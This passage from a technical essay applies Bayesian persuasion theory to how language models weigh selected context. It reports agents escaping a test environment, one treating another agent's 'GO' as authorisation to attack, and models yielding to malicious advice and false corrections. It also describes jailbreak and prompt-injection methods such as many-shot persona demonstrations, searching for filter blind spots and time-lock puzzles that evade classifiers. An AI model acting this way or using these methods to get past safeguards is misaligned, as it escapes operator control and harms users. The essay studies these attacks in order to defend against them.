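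This conviction rate is below the 60% ceiling because the deciding result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 59%, when 50% would be enough to convict. Weaker tests overshoot by less. If they point to guilt 51% of the time for guilty defendants and 49% for innocent ones, the conviction rate rises to 59%. A patient prosecutor can therefore get very close to the ceiling just by choosing when to stop testing, without designing a clever investigation.

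The guarantee depends on a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Some statisticians treat every value of an unknown average, from minus infinity to plus infinity, as equally likely, so the probabilities have no finite total. With normally distributed data, someone who chooses when to stop collecting data can always make such a statistician 95% sure that an average is positive when it is exactly zero.

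The limit also assumes that the truth stays fixed. If the truth can change, the receiver's belief may drift without any message, and the sender can gain by timing its disclosures. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a model of this by Ely.

### Hiding the unfavourable results

A prosecutor who can hide results is in a much stronger position, at least against a judge who does not suspect it. Three of the 60/40 results pointing to guilt are enough to convict if the judge believes they are the only results. For an innocent defendant, getting three takes seven or eight tests on average. The prosecutor can get every defendant convicted by discarding the other results.

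A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing would learn nothing from those three results, since a prosecutor who can run any number of tests will always find them. The judge's belief would stay at 30%, and the judge would acquit every defendant. Hiding data lets a sender exceed the limit only if the receiver misunderstands how the evidence reached it. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a language model correctly accounts for this.

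The examples also give the prosecutor control over everything the judge sees. A defence lawyer with tests of their own would change the calculation.

### Narrow channels

A sender may also have too little room to say what would be most persuasive. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives the example of a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half of the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they need to be at least 87.5% sure that a project is good before they approve it. With unlimited communication, the firm can get 57% of its projects approved, which is again p/t.

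Now suppose the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it uses its messages on half of the projects and ignores the rest, it gets 29% of all projects approved. It does better by pairing the projects and saying "good" whenever both are good, and one time in six when only one is. Investors who hear "good" are 87.5% sure of each project and approve both, which raises the approval rate to 33%. By grouping more and more projects together, the firm can approach 51.9% but cannot exceed it.

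Under Le Treust and Tomala's general limit, messages cannot reduce the receiver's uncertainty, on average, by more than the channel's capacity. In this example, the capacity is half a bit per project, but the unrestricted optimum requires about 0.69 bits.

Limits of this kind give little protection to a receiver with a strong prior, because the sender's best signal almost always produces the same message and so conveys little information on average. The prosecutor's optimal investigation conveys about 0.28 bits per case. For a one-in-a-million claim and a threshold of 50%, the optimal signal conveys about 0.00002 bits. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies a different restriction, in which the sender has only a few messages but each can be perfectly precise. A sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so this restriction wouldn't affect the prosecutor,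 who needs only two.

### Hard calculations

The best signal in the courtroom example can be found with one line of arithmetic. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) shows that finding it can be much harder when there are many possible actions. In one of the paper's examples, a financial adviser cares about long-term returns and an investor cares only about short-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be low, moderate or high in the short term, and only moderate stocks do well in the long term. The investor ends up with a moderate stock a third of the time whether the adviser reveals everything or nothing. The adviser's best policy is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend one at random. The investor does best to follow this advice, and gets a moderate stock five times out of nine.

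With two stocks, there are nine combinations to consider, but the number grows exponentially as stocks are added. Dughmi and Xu found that the difficulty depends on how the options differ:

- If the options are independent and all have the same distribution of payoffs, a computer can find the best signal efficiently.
- If they are independent but have different distributions, even calculating the sender's best average payoff is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle.
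- If the sender can only draw random samples of the payoffs, an efficient method comes as close to the optimum as desired, provided the receiver will follow advice that is very slightly against its interests.

The sender is worse off if it doesn't know what the receiver wants. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that when the receiver's preferences are random, getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, even with two actions. No efficient method therefore exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Wojtowicz that discovering persuasive messages is also NP-hard.

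These results apply to the hardest cases and to senders who want a guarantee. A sender who accepts a reasonably good message can find one by trial and error, and anyone can then copy it.

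## Does that limit protect a language model?

The ceiling of p/t holds only for a receiver that knows how the sender chose its evidence. A language model normally receives only the chosen text, and if it interprets that text without accounting for how it was chosen, the ceiling does not protect it from a deliberate sender.

### From the courtroom to the conversation

Each term in the courtroom example has a rough counterpart in a conversation with a model.

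| Term | Courtroom | Conversation with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | One prosecutor | Everyone who writes into the context, including people who don't know that a model will read it |
| Receiver | The judge | The model |
| Prior p | 30%, known to both sides | The persona's prior weight, which a sender can only estimate by testing |
| Threshold t | The judge convicts at 50% | Approximate, since a strict mixture responds in proportion to its posterior |
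| Signal | A rule for producing reports, which the judge knows | One finished text, with no record of what else the sender might have written |
| Commitment | The prosecutor must report the result | None, so the sender can discard any text that fails |
| State | Guilt or innocence | Unclear |

The signal is the part of the theory that fits a language model worst. The judge discounts a "guilty" report because he knows that three in seven innocent defendants get one. A model that reads fourteen callous demonstrations has no comparable figure for how often someone would have written them anyway. Experiments in which language models play both sender and receiver can also leave this information out. In Cheng and You's set-up, the sender model is told the truth and writes a message. The receiver model gets the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not the rule that the sender followed. Li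 and colleagues stay closer to the theory by stating the sender's commitment in words in their dialogue games.

The commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes is also missing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that models giving advice usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a rule that others can verify, so cheap talk describes them better than Bayesian persuasion. Someone writing a jailbreak is in the same position, and can also try hundreds of texts in separate conversations and keep the one that works.

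The freedom to run private experiments and choose which results to show can hurt a sender facing a sophisticated receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one experiment publicly, then runs more in private and shows only selected results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from selecting results, the sender can no longer get the full commitment payoff.

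In the running example, fourteen chosen demonstrations exceed the ceiling of two in a million because the ceiling is an average over all possible texts, weighted by the probability the receiver assigns to each. The receiver assigns a very low probability to a run of fourteen callous answers, but the sender supplies one deliberately.

The limit still applies to ordinary contexts, which nobody wrote or selected to bring out the persona. If the distribution of contexts the model predicts matches its real traffic, at most 2,000 ordinary contexts in a billion will ever raise the persona's probability to 50%. A developer who tests the model only on logged conversations may therefore almost never see the persona and conclude that no context can bring it out.

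### What does the sender know?

Evidence can inform the judge because it depends on whether the defendant is guilty. If the state is the character that the model should play, a user's text doesn't depend on the state in this way, because the developer settled it in training and the user has no private information about it. A sophisticated receiver would therefore keep the persona's probability at one in a million, however many callous demonstrations the user wrote.

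Pre-training instead teaches a model to treat a speaker's earlier lines as evidence of how that speaker will continue. This works in a novel or a forum thread, where callous lines usually come from callous speakers. The connection no longer holds when a user writes the Assistant's earlier lines, although the text looks the same. The models that Bigelow and colleagues tested behaved like naive receivers in this respect, taking up the persona even though the experimenters had supplied all the earlier answers.

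Users know what they want, so a request to play a pirate is strong evidence that the user would like the model to play one. The model can then decide whether to do so without concluding that it has always been a pirate.

The state may also be a fact about the user. Suppose that one in ten people who ask about the maximum dose of a sedative are doctors, and that every doctor says so. If a tenth of the others falsely claim to be doctors, the claim raises the probability that a user is a doctor from 10% to 53%. If half of them do, it rises only to 18%, and if all of them do, it stays at 10%. Anyone can type the claim, so the more a model will do for doctors, the more people will falsely claim to be doctors, and the weaker the claim will be as evidence.

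The more the two sides' interests differ, the less information cheap talk can carry. In the classic model by Crawford and Sobel, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's guess to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* calculates the most detailed message that remains credible. With a bias of 0.01, the sender can credibly say which of seven ranges the number is in. With 0.04 there are four ranges, and with 0.12 only two. Once the bias is large enough, the receiver learns nothing, an outcome economists call babbling.

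*The Confidence Game* (2026) notes that later models add a cost of lying. A hospital login is better evidence than a sentence about being a doctor because it is much harder for an outsider to produce. People do not always apply this logic either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and others in which they trusted them too little.

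### Inference that allows for selection

To correct for selection, a receiver has to ask how probable it is that the sender would show this text, instead of how probable it is that the persona would write it:

P(state | text) ∝ P(sender shows this text | state) × P(state)

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths developed this kind of reasoning for teaching. In their model, the learner assumes that a helpful teacher picked the examples, and the teacher picks them for a learner who assumes this. This is why one example was enough in Zhu's threshold problem once the learner knew about the teacher. Under the same formula, examples count for less if the sender would have shown them regardless.

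Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a version by Oktar and colleagues that covers helpful and selfish speakers. It gives each speaker a benevolence λ between 0 and 1:

speaker's reward = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own gain)

The speaker tends to choose the statement that would bring the highest reward if the listener took it at face value. A vigilant listener takes this into account when inferring what is probably true. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buying it gives the listener a reward of 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The seller gets a reward of 1 from any sale, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of making a recommendation by 7.4. A recommendation from a wholly selfish seller leaves the listener 50% sure that the product is good. This rises to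 64% if the seller gives equal weight to both rewards (λ = 0.5), and to 88% if the seller is wholly benevolent.

Missing evidence can be informative too. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) calls a message verifiable if it must contain the truth but need not tell the whole truth. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sceptical receiver can sometimes force a sender of verifiable messages to reveal everything. For example, sellers might have goods with a certified quality from 1 to 10, in equal numbers. If buyers value goods with no certificate on display at the average of 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show the certificate. The remaining goods then average 3, so the sellers with a 4 or 5 show theirs. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst goods have no certificate on display.

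Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers never got one, buyers can't take silence as a sign of the worst quality, so certified sellers with a quality of 4 or less can withhold their certificates and pass as uncertified. Buyers would then value goods shown without a certificate at about 4.6. In a more general version of the game, *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds outcomes that range from full disclosure to none.

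A language model is usually like the second group of buyers. People leave things out of a prompt for many innocent reasons, so the model can infer little from an omission unless it knows what a complete record would contain, such as every message in an email thread.

A receiver can also commit to a decision rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) considered a speaker who knows two facts about a request and a receiver who can check only one of them. Suppose each fact has a score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the receiver should agree if the scores add up to at least 1. The speaker always wants agreement, so he offers the higher score for checking. A naive receiver assumes the other score averages one half and agrees whenever the checked score is above one half, which is the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Requiring a score of at least two thirds cuts the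 error rate to one in six, because the stricter rule accounts for the speaker choosing which score to show.

*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) extends the idea to speakers who will lie whenever the truth would not help them. A listener who understands what each speaker could claim in each situation can sometimes design the questions so that even lies help narrow down the truth. A strategic speaker may respond by misleading the listener about what speakers could claim, as some con artists do.

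### A limit on what suspicious text can prove

A receiver can protect itself from manipulators without identifying them, as long as it takes into account that some senders are manipulators. The bound below comes from a short calculation, not from the literature.

Suppose a receiver believes that a share ε of contexts come from manipulators, who write the same things whatever the truth is. Let M(text) be the probability that a manipulator would send a particular text. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the same text from an honest source, if the persona is the right character and if it is not. The ratio that multiplies the odds of the persona is then

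[ (1 − ε) · P₁(text) + ε · M(text) ] / [ (1 − ε) · P₀(text) + ε · M(text) ]

Removing the first term of the denominator can only make the ratio larger, and leaves

(1 − ε) · P₁(text) / [ ε · M(text) ] + 1

If manipulators would send this text at least as often as the persona would write it, then M is at least as large as P₁, and the expression is at most (1 − ε)/ε + 1 = 1/ε.

With a manipulator share of 1%, text of this kind can multiply the odds by at most 100 (4.6 nats), however long the context is. It can therefore raise the persona's probability from one in a million to at most about one in ten thousand. The table applies this bound to the running example, assuming that manipulators imitate the persona exactly.

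| Demonstrations | Posterior at face value | With ε of one in a million | With ε of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.010% |
| 14 | 55% | 35% | 0.010% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.010% |

Even the tiny manipulator share in the third column keeps the persona from passing even odds. When a persona and a manipulator would write exactly the same text, the receiver has to judge by which of the two is more common, so a persona can pass even odds only if its prior odds are higher than the manipulator share. Keeping this persona below a more cautious threshold of 1% would take a manipulator share of about one in ten thousand.

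For the limit to hold, the suspicion has to apply to the author of the whole context. If the receiver instead gave each demonstration an independent 1% chance of being manipulative, each would still count as 0.98 nats of evidence. The persona would then become more likely than not after fifteen demonstrations instead of fourteen, because it is very unlikely that all fourteen would be manipulative by chance.

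The bound also depends on what the receiver believes manipulators write. If it thinks a manipulator is ten times less likely than the persona to write a given text, the limit for that text rises to about 10/ε. No receiver can avoid this for every possible text, because the probabilities in M and P₁ each add up to 1, so M can't exceed P₁ for some texts without falling below it for others. A manipulator can get past the limit by using a new approach that the receiver associates with honest writers, until the receiver learns to expect it.

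The protection also restricts honest users, because the same limit applies to their text. With an ε of 1%, a character with a prior of 5% can still reach a probability of 84%, but one with a prior of one in a million cannot become likely, however good the user's reasons are. Once a novelist who wants a convincing murderer has reached the limit, more examples don't help. The novelist needs evidence that a manipulator could not easily supply, or an instruction from someone entitled to give it. A request for the pirate keeps almost all of its weight, because manipulators have no interest in it. If the model could tell who had written each part of the context, it could use a smaller ε for the more trustworthy parts.

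### Do models discount evidence from interested parties?

Researchers have mostly tested this with answers and advice instead of personas. In simple settings, models adjust for a source's motives. Wu and colleagues had two players estimate differences between numbers of coloured dots. The second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's actual answer, supposedly obtained by spying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their estimates less towards the advice than towards the spied answer, and less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating. Asking the models to reason step by step made both kinds of information influence them more.

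The researchers then varied the recommender's commission and closeness to the listener. For four leading models that did not reason at length before answering, the effect of a recommendation closely followed the Oktar model, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. The correlation was about 0.7 for two of OpenAI's early reasoning models and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

This did not carry over to real advertising. When three of the models judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them, but to no more than 0.31. The fit was generally worse for longer segments, which suggests that the models lost track of the motive among the other details. All of these models are now old.

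In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models played the court in historical London trials and received the evidence in three instalments. Without special instructions, they updated in a roughly Bayesian way and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. Larger models updated more consistently. The experiment shows that models can weigh evidence, but not that they can correct for selective presentation, because by the end they had seen all the evidence in the set.

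Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the correction on the log-odds scale. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. The hint moved the log-odds of that answer by about the same average amount whether its starting probability was 10% or 90%. This is how a Bayesian would respond to a fixed piece of evidence, but the size of the shift was wrong. If a source picks the right one of four answers with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its hint should move the log-odds by

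log [ 3r / (1 − r) ]

That is 1.1 nats for a source that is right half the time, zero for one that is right 25% of the time, and negative for anything worse. Yet the two models in this test moved substantially towards the hint even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. A hint from an openly malicious source still moved them slightly towards its answer, and an explicit warning reduced but did not remove the effect of a quoted hint. The models did move away from an answer when the hint said it was not correct, so they could respond to negative evidence stated directly.

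Guo and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. They rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to rely on both, though more on the informative one. Their language models were all small, with around two or three billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the strongest models.

Larger models also follow bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack real infrastructure, then treated the word "GO" from another agent as authorisation. In the paper's experiments, six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, navigated websites, chose products and picked code changes. A second model advised them and was sometimes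 told to mislead them. The models succeeded in about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with malicious advice. There were only 24 different tasks, so the averages are rough, but the drop with malicious advice is large.

The models could generally recognise the bad advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising false information and rejecting it, in more than a million trials with six models. Those six models reliably spotted fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted them when combining several sources, sometimes after pointing out the fabrication in their own reasoning.

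They also inferred little from missing information. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), models negotiated over job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The sender knew up to 24 facts, and the receiver could pay to check some of the sender's claims. In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. Receivers rejected around half of the senders' claims, but three of the five models filled in the missing facts with guesses that were almost exactly average. Some leniency was reasonable because senders paid for every claim they made, so they had an innocent reason to leave facts out.

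### The price of suspicion

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under malicious advice by 18 percentage points. A "vigilance harness" raised it by 36 points, almost back to the level without advice. The harness prompts the model to choose without seeing the advice, has it rate the advised action separately, and uses the rating to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness.

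Both remedies also removed most of the benefit of good advice, lowering success by 16 and 17 points. The harness formula explains much of this. In a single-decision task, a model that expects to succeed 70% of the time will follow advice over its own choice only if it rates the advised action at about 0.9 or higher. The average rating for good advice was far below that.

An agent that doubts an honest source can come to harm, not just miss a benefit. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others. In games where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that expressed doubt about the warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that did not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%.

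A model that rarely gives in to manipulation may therefore simply reject all corrections, true or false. To test for this, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and questions they had answered wrongly. They measured how much more readily each model accepted true corrections than false ones, in standard deviations. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, while Llama 3.3 gave in at least 96% of the time when the user was wrong. Four models became worse at telling true corrections from false ones when the user cited a textbook, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

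When told to change an answer only for good reasons, Llama gave in to false claims of authority 11% of the time, down from 97%. It also accepted fewer true corrections under the same pressure, 38% instead of 99%. The instruction lowered both rates for GPT-6 Luna too, but didn't improve its judgement.

A fixed rule worked much better. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models never broke the rule in 960 conversations each, and made the change for at least 98% of verified users. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Ministral 3B broke the rule 58 times, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. The simulated users argued, cited sources and repeated themselves,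 but they did not try to forge the system's report, the only evidence the rule relies on.

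## Does filtering or labelling the context help?

Context sanitization means removing, rewriting or labelling suspicious text before the model acts on it, rather than relying on the model to discount it. Operators usually use it against prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions for the model in a web page, an email or a file. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), the goal is to remove the injected instructions and keep as much useful text as possible, although nothing reliably marks the boundary between them.

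### Filtering as added noise

In the courtroom example, a filter would replace or remove each of the prosecutor's reports based on that report alone. Statisticians call the result a garbling of the original signal, because anyone with the original could produce the garbled version by adding noise. Under Blackwell's theorem, which *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) sets out, one signal is a garbling of another exactly when it is no more useful for any decision, provided the receiver makes the best use of both.

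The data-processing inequality makes a narrower claim, that garbling cannot increase the amount of information about the state. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) gives a general form for measures of how far apart two distributions are, and the average evidence for a persona is one such measure. Averaged over the texts that the persona would write,

log [ P₁(filtered text) / P₀(filtered text) ] ≤ log [ P₁(text) / P₀(text) ]

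Filtering can still make a single text stronger evidence for the persona. Suppose that 20% of the persona's remarks are mild insults and 20% are harsh ones, compared with 10% and 1% for other speakers. A mild insult then provides 0.7 nats of evidence for the persona, and a harsh one provides 3.0. If a filter rewrites both as the same neutral description of an insult, each provides 1.3 nats. The mild insult gains evidence, but a sender who would have chosen harsh insults loses more than half of the evidence per item.

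The noise also reduces accuracy for honest users. Suppose a document indicates which of two equally likely claims is true, and a reader who relies on it is right 90% of the time. If paraphrasing reverses the document's meaning one time in five, the reader will be right only 74% of the time.

A receiver that weighed evidence perfectly would not need a filter, because it could discount suspicious text by itself. Filtering can help a language model only because the model tends to take text that a sender has selected at face value. Some filters do harm for the same reason. Suppose a naive model reads fourteen callous demonstrations, each adding one nat to the log-odds of the one-in-a-million persona, and ten ordinary answers, each subtracting one nat. The log-odds end at −9.8. If a filter deletes the ten ordinary answers, the log-odds end at +0.2, the same as if a sender had hidden those answers.

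### Random misses and blind spots

Suppose a filter independently removes each demonstration in the running example with 90% probability. Fourteen have to survive, so the sender must supply 140 on average, or about 200 to be 95% sure that enough get through. In effect, the filter cuts the evidence per item supplied from 1 nat to 0.1.

The filter works even better when the context length is also limited. If the context has room for 100 demonstrations, about ten pass the filter and the posterior stays near 2%. But in about 12% of attempts, fourteen or more pass by chance, so a sender who can keep trying will succeed after about eight attempts on average.

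Now suppose that demonstrations come in ten kinds, and the filter always removes nine kinds and never removes the tenth. Tests on a random mixture would again show a removal rate of 90%. A sender who tries one kind at a time will find the kind that gets through within ten attempts, and then needs only fourteen demonstrations of that kind.

The first version of the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) protected only against requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then dropped the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

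A filter can miss evidence about character more easily than it can miss a harmful request. Each of the biographical facts about Hitler was true and innocuous, so a classifier that judges one item at a time has no basis for removing any of them.

### Deleting suspicious text

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against the same injections. The agents carried out software tasks by typing commands, and the files and command output they read contained planted instructions, such as to weaken a project's security settings. The comparison used five small or inexpensive models, 20 attacks, and up to ten tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that it had influenced what the agent did.

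| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Llama Guard, a classifier, blocks flagged text | 44% |
| Qwen Guard, a classifier, blocks flagged text | 44% |
| Paraphrase of everything the agent reads | 42% |
| Labels showing where each text came from | 26% |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's task | 14% |

The models did not all attempt the same tasks under every defence, so small differences mean little. Both classifiers were designed for chat and evidently do not work as well on commands hidden in files.

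A stricter classifier can stop most attacks, but it often also reduces how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested two classifiers on GPT-4o-mini against fixed and adaptive attacks. With no defence, the agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, and adaptive attacks succeeded 43% of the time. PIGuard cut attack success to 12% and task completion to 30%. On everyday errands, it cut attack success from 91% to 19% and task completion from 40% to 5%. Shopping was the only setting where it reduced attack success without reducing task completion. PromptGuard was less strict and barely changed attack success on GitHub and errands. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GitHub, so a test without adaptive attacks would have suggested that it blocked all attacks there.

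Some of the loss comes from deleting whole documents. *AutoDojo* measured ordinary work without an attack, while *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o finished the user's task during an attack. GPT-4o finished 61% of the time with no defence, 32% with a detector, and 68% with a sanitizer that tried to clean the text instead of deleting it.

### Paraphrases and summaries

Paraphrasing was first used to defend against near-gibberish strings that attackers find by automated search, which rewording destroys. An attack in ordinary language can survive because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the agent's own model rewrote its input as neutral, factual text before reading it. This lowered attack success by 16 percentage points on average, but two of the five models did slightly worse than without it. When Bayoumi and colleagues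 had a second model reword direct harmful requests, attack success fell from 34% to 31% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 22% to 14% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Rewording works much better when the evidence is in the style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested text that imitated a model's private reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. The text succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rephrased the same arguments without that style. Rewording would therefore do little against the Hitler facts, where the evidence is in the content.

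According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), paraphrasing will probably hurt performance on complicated or detailed prompts. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the model cannot start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas a classifier can run alongside the model.

Summaries discard more. Agents that work for hours summarise their context when it grows too long, which developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very long contexts. In real sessions, however, the summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread a file, but if the summary drops an instruction that the user typed once, such as "don't touch the database", the text that restrained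 the agent may exist nowhere else.

Routinely summarizing the context (compaction) is also an unreliable way to remove an unwanted persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far models' personas drift during long coding sessions and found that compaction neither reset the drift nor made it meaningfully worse.

### Limits on length

Shortening the context removes evidence without anyone having to identify it first. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user repeatedly pressed a model, with increasing force, to accept a wrong answer to a factual question, and then withdrew the pressure. Shnaidman tested seven small open models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if the answers returned almost exactly to what they had been without pressure.

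| Attempted remedy | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits to having been wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The pressure is cut from the context | 14 of 14 |

Removing only part of the misleading text was much less effective. In five badly affected combinations, the full history raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 percentage points, even after a request to ignore it. The increase was still 41 points with the most forceful message removed, and 28 with the medium one removed as well. To be effective, a length limit therefore has to exclude nearly all of the misleading text.

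The neutral summary worked better than compaction did in *ContextEcho*, probably because it deliberately left out the user's advocacy. These experiments changed a belief about a fact, not a character. The history also contained the model's own replies, so the user's claims may not account for the whole effect. Shnaidman treats complete deletion more as a benchmark than as a practical remedy, since real conversations also contain things the model needs.

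### What a fast filter cannot recognise

Better classifiers will catch some of what current ones miss, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses prompts that hide a harmful request behind a puzzle, which the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, so if it lets through 99% of innocent prompts, it will let through practically 99% of these.

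The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals.
- Cryptographic time-lock puzzles exist. They are quick to create, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that no shortcut or extra hardware can avoid. Most cryptographers believe that they do.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to conceal a message.
- The model solves the puzzle and acts on what it finds. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does so, and admit that its behaviour may be contrived.

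If the model shares a secret with the sender, even a filter slower than the model can fail. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, but only if the edits are mild enough for a hidden watermark to survive. The theorem doesn't cover filters that rewrite the text more drastically, but those may lose what the user meant.

None of this shows that an ordinary model has such a weakness. But the gap in ability between filter and model is real, because operators want filters to be cheap to run. A small classifier may let through a request in an unusual encoding that the large model behind it understands. Ball and colleagues argue that making the filter as capable as the model would not solve the problem, since someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it instead of the model.

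### Labelling the source

A label adds information to the context rather than garbling it. The software that assembles the context has a record of which words came from the user, a tool or the model, and the words alone do not contain this information. By Blackwell's theorem, a receiver that uses labels properly cannot be worse off for having them, so honest users need not lose anything.

For a persona, the label should tell the model which text isn't evidence about its own character. A retrieved web page is about equally probable whichever character the model is playing, so it should add nothing to the log-odds, even if its author is callous. The model's own earlier replies should count as evidence, and so should a request from someone entitled to choose the character. The experiment with tagged Hitler facts showed that models can keep separate totals in this way.

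Developers reinforce labels by teaching models an instruction hierarchy. In training, they reward the model for obeying the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. This training does not cover a page of callous dialogue, because the page contains no instructions.

The available tests count the commands a model obeys, so they are only indirect evidence about character. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, labels more than halved attack success overall and lowered it for all five models. They also reduced task completion by 18 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 4 for GPT-4o-mini. Repeating the instruction to follow only the user's task reduced attack success further, but its effect on normal work ranged from a 42-point gain for one model to a 17-point loss for another.

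Training a model to keep instructions and data apart had a similar effect. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, compared with 26% for ordinary Llama. For the larger version, the rates were 8% and 30%. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, which made it more robust to kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training and improved its score on a test for needless refusals from 0.79 to 1.00. Models still handle conflicts with tool results less reliably. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), they prioritized the system prompt over a conflicting user message 85% of the time on average, but prioritized the user over a conflicting tool result only 70% of the time.

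Labels help less when the user is the attacker, because then the whole message is suspect. Bayoumi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, first with one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests, then with an attacking model that had ten attempts at each request. They also measured how often the model refused harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

| Defence | Success with a fixed prompt | Success within ten attempts | Harmless questions refused |
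|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 74% | 10% |
| Reminder of safety rules after the message | 23% | 60% | 11% |
| Message labelled as data | 20% | 57% | 12% |
| Label, reminder and a check of the reply | 10% | 45% | 20% |

If every attempt against labelled messages had an independent 20% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. The measured rate was 57%, so the defence seems to fail repeatedly on some requests and hold on others. The attacker did not need to learn much from the replies, since one that never saw them still got past the strongest defence 41 times in a sample of 100 requests.

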